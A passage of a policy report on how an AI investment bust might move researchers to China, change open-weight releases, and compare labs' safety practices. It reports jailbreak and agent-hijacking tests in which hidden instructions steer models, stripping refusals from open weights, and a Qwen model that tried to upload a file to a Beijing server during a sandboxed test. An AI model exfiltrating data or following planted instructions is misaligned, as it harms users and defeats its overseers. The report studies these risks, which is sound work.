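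A 1986 Supreme Court ruling is a partial precedent. The Court held that a bankrupt company's trustee could not abandon property, in this case a site with contaminated oil, in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A government could try the same argument about dangerous weights, but it would first need a law that treated them as a hazard.

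## Where would laid-off researchers go?

If a lab goes bankrupt, its researchers can resign long before a judge approves the sale of its models, and its creditors cannot stop them. Most researchers laid off by American labs would probably join other American employers. Some would go to China, where a few experienced people could help Chinese developers significantly.

### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

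Frontier labs don't publish staff lists, so most studies count researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) is the largest, and counts anyone with a first degree from a Chinese university as Chinese-origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed a small group of Chinese-origin researchers for six years. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, and CSET looked at Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in America.

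| Study | People counted | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | More than 10,000 of the 25,677 NeurIPS 2025 authors | 41% work in China, 34% in the US | One conference, many academics |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin NeurIPS 2019 authors in the US | By 2025, 87 were still there and 10 were in China | Small group, already established |
| Hoover Institution | 271 DeepSeek authors with known employers | 53.5% had never worked or studied outside China | Only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers |
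| CSET | Chinese AI doctorates in the US through 2018 | Nine in ten stayed at least five years | Old data |

In 2022, by Carnegie's count, 46% of these researchers worked in the United States and 27% in China. China has since overtaken the United States, largely because it now produces more researchers and keeps more of them. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69% in three years.

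American employers still depend heavily on graduates of Chinese universities. In 2022, these graduates made up 38% of top AI researchers at US organizations, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie found that the share had risen by four percentage points by 2025.

Carnegie also reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. This ratio does not measure returns to China, although IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) took it to mean that one researcher moved back for every 30 in the United States.

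These figures don't show that China has more people who can train a frontier model. The top two employers in Carnegie's ranking are universities. Frontier labs keep much of their best work secret, so their staff may not appear at NeurIPS. Stan (2026) points out in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories are also self-reported.

Sheehan and Zhuang provide the best estimate of returns, but it covers only 100 people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The six years it covers were also very good for American AI. Across all sciences, the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to figures cited by ICAS, a research group in Washington. The share of them who went to China rose from 48% to 67%. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing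 exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that the trend has continued.

### What a researcher takes along

A published paper describes the method that worked, but the people who ran the experiments also know which methods failed, which small-scale results stopped holding in larger models, and how to tell whether a training run is failing or has a temporary problem. Much of this is tacit knowledge, learned by doing and hard to write down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Someone who has spent a few months dealing with such interruptions will probably waste less time on the next run.

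In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded using written instructions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, but some laboratories with such contact still failed.

Researchers also keep their contacts, so they can ask a former colleague whether an idea is worth trying. Visa and travel limits could reduce this exchange. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, predicts that elite researchers will still find ways to move but that students and mid-career engineers will move less. Li said the "tacit layer," the know-how that people don't write down, stops moving.

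A laid-off researcher cannot take the lab's chips to a new employer, and taking its code would be theft. The researcher also loses the team, unless a rival hires most of it. Losing the team matters because no one person understands a whole frontier training run. A specialist in training data, for example, may know little about keeping thousands of chips working together.

Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees Sheehan and Zhuang discuss, shows how much one person can still do. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. But he also needed more than a billion dollars and a large staff, most of whom he had to recruit in China.

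### What would influence their choice

Laid-off researchers on work visas would have to decide most quickly. Foreign researchers on H-1B or O-1 visas can stay for up to 60 days after losing a job while they look for another. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed ending this grace period. Under the proposal, they would have to leave as soon as their employment ended, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026). Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen objects in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) that the change would push talent out of the American labor market. The public comment period closed on November 10, and NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) lists no date for the rule to take effect.

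The rule would not affect citizens or green card holders. But Chinese-born workers often wait years for a green card because the law limits how many go to people from each country, so a sudden layoff would harm them more than most workers.

The administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for H-1B petitions that count toward the annual cap, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). Most people who already hold an H-1B could therefore change employers without triggering the fee. It would do more to discourage labs from hiring new foreign graduates, so fewer of them would gain frontier experience in America.

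For laid-off researchers, the main alternative to leaving the United States would be another American employer. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the company's entire staff within days, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Google, Meta and Amazon could also hire many researchers. In a bust they would hire fewer people and pay less, but they would still have far more computing power than Chinese labs. Researchers care about computing power, so a lab that stopped training large models might lose its best people even without layoffs.

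Chinese companies can pay well. Top specialists there earn up to 20 million yuan a year, or nearly $3 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is less than American labs have offered their most famous recruits, but it would be much more attractive after a crash. Shares that researchers cannot sell for years are a strong reason to stay at a lab, unless the shares become worthless.

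Such jobs are limited, though. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Chinese companies also hire a lot from one another. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year, and about 30 went to Tencent. If the bust hurt Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot too, returning researchers would compete with people those companies had just laid off.

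California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements, so a laid-off researcher can start at a competitor the next day. Trade-secret law still limits what they can take with them. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential AI files while secretly working with Chinese companies. Using a remembered lesson about what not to try is much harder to prove than copying files.

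The US government could also restrict who works for Chinese AI labs. In October 2022 it barred "US persons" from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a license, and American staff left several Chinese companies. A similar rule for AI labs would cover citizens and green card holders, but it would probably not apply to a Chinese citizen who had lost an American visa and gone home. Ending the grace period would therefore push out the researchers the government had the least power to keep from joining Chinese labs.

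Beijing's policies may deter some laid-off researchers from moving to China. The country has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But it has made leaving harder. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that rules in force since September 15 allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security". Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, relays a Bloomberg report that leading AI specialists need permission to travel abroad and that some of their spouses and children now do too. A researcher with a partner or children in California might hesitate to take a job under these restrictions.

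### Soviet weapons scientists and Taiwanese chip engineers

The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons scientists with salaries that were late or almost worthless. Western governments feared that the scientists would sell their skills to Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. The center spent roughly $800 million on projects involving some 70,000 people, or about $11,000 each.

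Scientists did not leave for hostile states in large numbers, though the center was only one of the reasons. Many found other work in Russia or moved to the West, and Russia restricted travel by people who knew secrets. The best evidence that the money helped is a survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, but scientists with Western grants were significantly less willing.

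These programs also paid many people they were not meant for. In 2007 Congress's auditors found that, in the projects they checked from a related US Energy Department program, more than half the scientists had never claimed any weapons experience. Missing even one weapons expert could be dangerous. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert with a long career in his own country's nuclear weapons program had helped Iran develop explosives technology.

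The Taiwanese case is closer to AI because the engineers went to commercial rivals for better jobs. Liang Mong-song had been a leading researcher at TSMC and then worked for Samsung until 2017, when he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had been struggling to move beyond 28-nanometer chips, and it reached 14 nanometers about two years after he arrived. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

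| Generation | TSMC began volume production | SMIC began producing | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16 nm (TSMC) and 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | About 3 years |

SMIC advanced very quickly after Liang arrived, but its lag behind TSMC shrank by only about a year because TSMC was advancing too. By the end of 2022, TSMC was making 3-nanometer chips with machines that SMIC was not allowed to buy. Without Liang, SMIC might have fallen further behind.

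Hongxin Semiconductor, another Chinese company, based in Wuhan, made an equally famous hire in 2019, TSMC's former research chief Chiang Shang-yi. It ran out of money the next year and closed without producing a chip. Chinese AI labs are better placed than Hongxin because they already have strong teams and working models, but like SMIC they cannot buy all the equipment they want.

### Could they move into safety research?

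Some laid-off researchers would probably like to work on making AI safer, and many have useful skills. Someone who has trained large models can study how they work inside or build tests for dangerous behavior. Funding them would be difficult. Employing 300 researchers at $600,000 each a year, with $400,000 for salary and the rest for computing and overhead, would cost $180 million a year. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing for research and future models in early 2026. Even at that salary, many would have to accept a large pay cut.

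Private donors might be unable to help in a bust, because much of the money for safety research comes from technology fortunes. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund closed too, and some safety researchers lost grants they had been counting on. Governments would be more reliable, but they would need to have a program ready, because a researcher with a 60-day visa grace period cannot wait a year for a grant. That researcher would also need an employer able to sponsor them.

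The Soviet programs suggest paying people with specific knowledge rather than anyone who once worked at a lab. A few dozen people who have led large training runs probably matter more to China's progress than several hundred other researchers. They would also be the hardest to attract to safety work, since Google and Meta would want to hire them too.

### How much the lag could shrink

If Carnegie's sample is typical, roughly 3,700 of the NeurIPS 2025 authors were Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, and about 10,500 authors worked in China. If a bust sent a tenth of the 3,700 to China in one year, China would gain 370 researchers, an increase of about 3.5%. Sheehan and Zhuang found that a similar share had taken six years to leave.

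Some of these researchers would be worth much more than average because they would know how American labs work. A generous assumption is that they would raise the pace of Chinese progress by 10%, from 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index to 15.4. If Western progress had halved, a Chinese developer that started 8 points behind and made all its own progress would then catch up in a little under 12 months instead of 14. If the Western pace had not changed, catching up would take almost six years.

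Knowledge of one important method could give a larger boost, but only once. If, on the day the first reasoning models came out, DeepSeek had hired a researcher who knew OpenAI's method, it could have saved at most the 130 days it took to release R1. It would probably have saved less time than that, because it still had to train the model. A researcher who knew about an unreleased OpenAI method could have saved it more.

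Hiring laid-off researchers would therefore probably shorten the lag by one to four months, mostly in the first year or two. It could help a program short of experienced people, such as the UAE's, more. In China, the effect might shrink over time if labs hand more of their research work over to AI models, because running those models takes chips.

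## Would a funding squeeze produce more open-weight models or fewer?

Publishing a model's weights gives the finished product free to anyone who can run it, whereas a researcher who changes jobs takes along only part of what a lab knows. A funding squeeze would probably lead more people to use open-weight models, because they are cheap, but after the first year or so labs would probably publish fewer new ones near the frontier.

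Once a lab has trained a model, publishing the weights costs almost nothing. The lab mainly gives up sales, since any cloud company can then offer the same model without having paid to train it. A squeeze affects both how many strong models labs train and how many of those they publish. Suppose, hypothetically, that labs train 20 strong models a year and publish 10. If a bust cut the number trained to 12, labs would have to publish 10 of the 12 to keep the supply of open models the same.

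### Why companies give models away

Little-known labs publish their models' weights to attract developers. A programmer who builds a product around Moonshot's Kimi may later pay Moonshot to run the model. But that income comes slowly, and the programmer can pay another host instead, so this motive weakens when a lab needs cash.

A lab in that position could delay publishing its weights rather than stop publishing them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and Zhipu waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A lab short of money could extend the delay to six months. At its recent pace, the frontier would rise 7 points on Epoch AI's index in that time.

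Stability AI, a British company, shows what can happen when a publisher of open-weight models has little else to sell. It gave away the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and became famous, but it spent far more than it earned. In December 2023 it began charging businesses to use its newer models. Its founder resigned three months later, and new investors had to rescue the company.

Companies that make their money from other products can give models away more freely. Nvidia gains when people run free models on its chips, and Alibaba gains when people rent its cloud to run them. This motive can survive a bust. IBM promised to spend $1 billion on the free operating system Linux in 2001, in the middle of the dot-com crash, because it sold servers and services to companies that used Linux.

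Free models can also weaken rivals. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta could afford to publish its Llama models because selling access to AI was not its business. A bust would make this tactic more effective, since a rival that depends on model sales would already be in trouble. But if the rival failed, Meta would have less reason to keep paying for free models.

Publishing also helps with recruitment, because many researchers want others to see and use their work. This advantage matters less when laid-off researchers are looking for jobs.

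Foreign customers' distrust gives labs, especially Chinese ones, a more durable reason to release open weights. A foreign company that runs Moonshot's Kimi on its own machines does not have to send its data to China, and Moonshot cannot cut off its access. American restrictions on American models make open Chinese models more appealing, as The Cairo Review argues. Foreign customers would still have these concerns in a bust, but those who run their own copies may pay the developer nothing.

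### Who could afford to continue

The last column of the table is a judgment about a long bust.

| Publisher | Who pays | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax | Mostly investors | Longer delays, then fewer models |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Tencent, CATL and other investors | Continue while its cash lasts |
| Alibaba | Its shopping and cloud businesses | Publish smaller models, sell the best |
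| Nvidia | Its chip sales | Continue on a smaller budget |
| Meta | Its advertising | Publish when it hurts rivals |
| Mistral | Private investors, including the chip-equipment maker ASML | Depends on new funding |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Stop, or publish only small models |
| Public institutes | Governments and donors | Continue, far from the frontier |

Meta has the money to publish frontier models but has become less willing to do so. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published, and in April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without releasing the weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019, but they were much weaker than the models it sold.

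Public institutes depend least on investors, but their budgets are small. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that publishes its training data as well as its weights, won $152 million from the US government and Nvidia in 2025. That would cover less than a third of the cost of a training run the size of Grok 4's.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

In November 2026, two Chinese companies made opposite choices about releasing model weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, as it had promised in its announcement on the Kimi website. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without publishing the weights.

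Alibaba is much the richer company, so ability to pay does not explain the difference. Alibaba also changed course quickly. In August it released Qwen3.8-Max, the first open-weight model in its top line, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). In the launch post for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba promised open weights only for smaller models in the family.

Qwen4-Max was not clearly stronger than Kimi K3.1. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba had also removed training data meant to improve attack skills, so fear of misuse probably wasn't why it withheld the weights.

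The most likely reason is commercial. If nobody else can host Qwen4-Max, its users have to go through Alibaba. PyTorchKR notes that Alibaba charges 25% less for input text than it did with the earlier model, which suggests that it wanted more cloud customers. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business, and attention from developers may help it sell shares in 2027.

These two cases count against a simple rule that rich companies publish and poor ones don't. But neither company was short of money at the time, so the cases don't show what Moonshot would do if its investors left.

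### What China's export curbs would cover

The Chinese government could also limit open releases, even if the labs opposed it. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On October 16 two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports.

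The table combines details from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which works from the ministries' own text, and from EconoTimes.

| Technology or use | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or at least 10²⁶ training calculations, or a place in the world's top ten on public tests | Needs a license |
| AI technology for finding software flaws | Needs a license |
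| AI technology for writing or altering malicious code | Banned |
| Models trained on China's "core data" (data the state considers vital to national security) and then offered as a service | Banned |
| New open-source releases | Eligible for automatic licenses |
| Use of a model through a website, an app or a developer interface | Not covered |
| Technology that is already public | Not covered |

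Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max both appear to exceed the 2-trillion-parameter threshold, although the ministries don't name any models. Alibaba would not need a license to sell access to Qwen4-Max over the internet, but Moonshot would need one to publish a similar model. The draft therefore makes closed models slightly simpler to offer abroad, even with automatic licenses.

One part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register before they export anything on the draft list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases by October 22, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot's November release also shows that the draft did not stop large open models. The ministries took comments until November 15.

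The Chinese government says it wants to prevent misuse and loss of control over technology, and Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) quotes no plan to end open releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called for both open source and security in a July speech, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can stop open releases without doing so now.

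If a Western bust set American labs back, more Chinese models would enter the world's top ten and need a license under the existing rules. The Chinese government would also have more to lose by giving away world-leading models than it does by giving away models that trail. But it might accept that loss to get other countries to build on Chinese technology.

### Would free models cause a bust, or end with one?

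Some people expect free models to help cause the bust. If a customer can download a model almost as good as Claude, Anthropic has to lower its prices, its income falls short of its commitments, and investors leave. Webster says OpenAI and Anthropic already face cheaper competitors whose models customers can run and modify themselves. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the July launch of Kimi K3 worried investors for this reason.

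Investors have had this fear before. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Nine months later it became the first company worth $5 trillion. So far, free models have limited what American labs can charge but haven't stopped their growth. Anthropic's revenue kept rising fast in the third quarter of 2026 despite its price cuts, some of which were probably a response to OpenAI and Google.

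A closed model can also undercut rivals on price. Alibaba charges $4.50 for a million tokens of output from Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that the average task in one of its internal tests cost 62% less than with the previous model. If prices collapse, cheap Chinese services might do as much damage as free weights.

The opposite prediction is that a bust would end most free releases, because someone has to pay for them. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax would lose investment that they could not soon replace with sales revenue, and Chinese labs would have weaker American models to learn from, including through distillation.

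A funding squeeze could produce more open-weight models at first and fewer later. In the first year of a bust, labs would still have models trained with earlier funding. Idle data centers would offer cheap hosting, and customers trying to save money would switch to open models. A lab that had given up on selling a model might publish it to attract attention or please its staff. After the first year, labs would have fewer new models to publish.

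Bankruptcy would probably add few open models. A bankrupt lab's managers have to raise money for its creditors, so they could not simply give away weights that someone would buy. They might have little reason to withhold an obsolete model. Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after Grok 4 had replaced it.

A bust could not reduce the number of open models that already exist. If frontier development slowed, those models would stay competitive for longer. Open-weight AI could therefore become more important to customers even while its publishers were cutting back.

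### What changes once the weights are public

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix safeguards. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose this control when they publish weights. Anyone with a copy can train the model on examples of harmful requests and answers until it stops refusing such requests.

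Powerful open models still take a lot of hardware to run, though a criminal group could afford it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require the memory of at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 an hour.

GLM-5.3, which anyone can now download, is the clearest sign of the danger so far. Anthropic compared it on hacking tasks with Mythos Preview, its own model that had seemed too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments, so they do not show that anyone has used GLM-5.3 in a real attack.

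### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried to deal with this risk before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking. It traced the improvement to security material in the later training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

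It then compared the resulting model with a version that had kept the material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
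| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The table uses Moonshot's own figures, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Cutting the model's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But this undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so the model Moonshot published is still much better at hacking than K3. Most of the hacking skill apparently came with general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

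Removing data may work better in fields such as biology, which is easier to separate from a model's other uses than hacking is from programming. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material on biological threats out of small models' training data from the start. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such material, although they could use it if someone supplied it in a prompt. Moonshot, by contrast, intervened only in the later stages of training.

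Moonshot defends releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by arguing that it is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so it does not give attackers a new level of ability. It also says open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. The first argument holds only if closed models stay ahead. If a bust stopped American labs from advancing, Moonshot would have to hold back its next model or abandon the principle. Maier adds that outsiders could not check the comparison when Moonshot announced it. They can now test the published model, but not the version that kept the security material.

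Outside testing is also one of the main benefits of open weights. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to Stan. Researchers can test a closed model through its developer's service, but open weights also let them study a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment after the developer retires it.

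Open weights also limit how much power a few surviving companies could gain in a bust. If Google bought a failing rival and raised prices, hospitals and smaller governments could switch to a downloaded model. Users of an open model could keep running it after its developer failed, whereas customers of a closed lab might lose their service. But if Moonshot closed, nobody would be responsible for warning users of its Kimi models about dangerous flaws that researchers found later.

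## Do these developers take less care over safety?

Most Chinese developers publish no safety tests for most of their models, and few have gone as far as Moonshot, which removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take more visible care than any Chinese developer, but Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral score below the best Chinese developers.

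### How nine companies score

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used this evidence to grade nine companies in six areas. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). The table shows four of the six areas.

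| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
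| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders. "Current harms" covers models' scores on public safety benchmarks, the strength of their safeguards and the company's response to incidents. "Safety frameworks" covers published rules for what a company will do as risks grow. "Existential safety" covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

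The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But two of the American companies, Anthropic and xAI, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between those averages. By these scores, frontier work that moved from OpenAI to xAI would get slightly less care over safety than work that moved from OpenAI to Zhipu.

Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral became known for their open-weight models, and all four rank in the bottom five of the index. They score low partly because one indicator is whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which no developer can do once it has published the weights. This is a real weakness of open models, but it comes from the decision to publish, not from careless testing.

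Zhipu and Alibaba come closest to the leaders on current harms, where they are just behind OpenAI and Google and well ahead of Meta. This area depends most on how models behave and least on what companies write about themselves. But its benchmarks mostly test whether a model is honest and refuses harmful requests, not whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. That falls under risk assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F.

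The index has some biases. Five companies returned the institute's questionnaire, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. Those that did not return it lost credit for that, as well as any credit their answers might have earned. Companies also earn credit for endorsing a statement the institute organized in 2025 against building superintelligence. However, the institute's staff gave the reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits, and one of the seven reviewers runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The index does not cover Moonshot, Tencent or ByteDance, and it uses no evidence from after June 3.

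### What companies do but don't publish

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company with a low grade does little about safety or discloses little of what it does.

Chinese developers disclose little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813, although the companies could have tested them privately. These figures probably overstate the problem, because an average of 95 releases per company must include many minor variants. SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese companies, so the figures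 don't show how American companies would compare.

American labs publish more partly because they have to. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents. China requires some testing, but companies have to share the results only with regulators.

Some companies have also not published what they promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and Mistral were among 16 companies that pledged to publish frameworks for severe risks by early 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the index still recommends that both publish a full framework. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that 12 companies had published frameworks but did not always put them into practice.

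Outsiders can't compare how well the companies protect their models from theft, because the companies reveal so little about it. Known incidents don't establish which companies protect them better. In January 2025 security researchers found a DeepSeek database containing users' chats that was open to anyone on the internet. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and OpenAI did not tell the public.

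### What government tests found

The US government's CAISI tests models directly, so its results don't depend on what companies disclose. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The DeepSeek models gave harmful help in 95% to 100% of these tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the attacker's instructions.

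CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, without the extra filters that DeepSeek uses in its app. The results therefore make DeepSeek look less safe than it is for ordinary users of the app, but they are a fair measure of the risk of serious misuse, since a criminal would download the weights and leave out the filters.

A year later, CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak or hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But the model still helped write software exploits, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

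Weak safeguards matter more when a model is more capable. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes how American and British government agencies tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The American models could do more damage if their safeguards failed, so they need stronger safeguards just to keep the risk equal.

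CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, and because its stated role includes advancing American leadership in AI. For DeepSeek's V4, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which gives some protection against bias.

Chinese testers have found similar problems. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI also runs a platform that scores models from several countries on their dangerous abilities and their safeguards, then combines the two into a risk index. The newsletter reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. By August the risk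 indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### What Chinese rules require

Chinese law regulates AI more tightly than US federal law does, but mainly to control what models tell the public. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the public in China. A national standard for testing chatbots requires at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it is not supposed to answer. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. None of these pass marks concerns whether a model can help make a pathogen or evade its operators.

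The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A Chinese lab could therefore use a powerful unreleased model for its own research without registering it. Loss of control might well begin with such a model.

Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that companies concentrate on what regulators check. CAISI found the model heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Such censorship is poor evidence of care about catastrophic risk, because a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square can still write a working exploit. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese labs treat safety largely as compliance, and that regulators pay more attention to content than to catastrophic misuse. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues that some of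 what the Chinese state counts as AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

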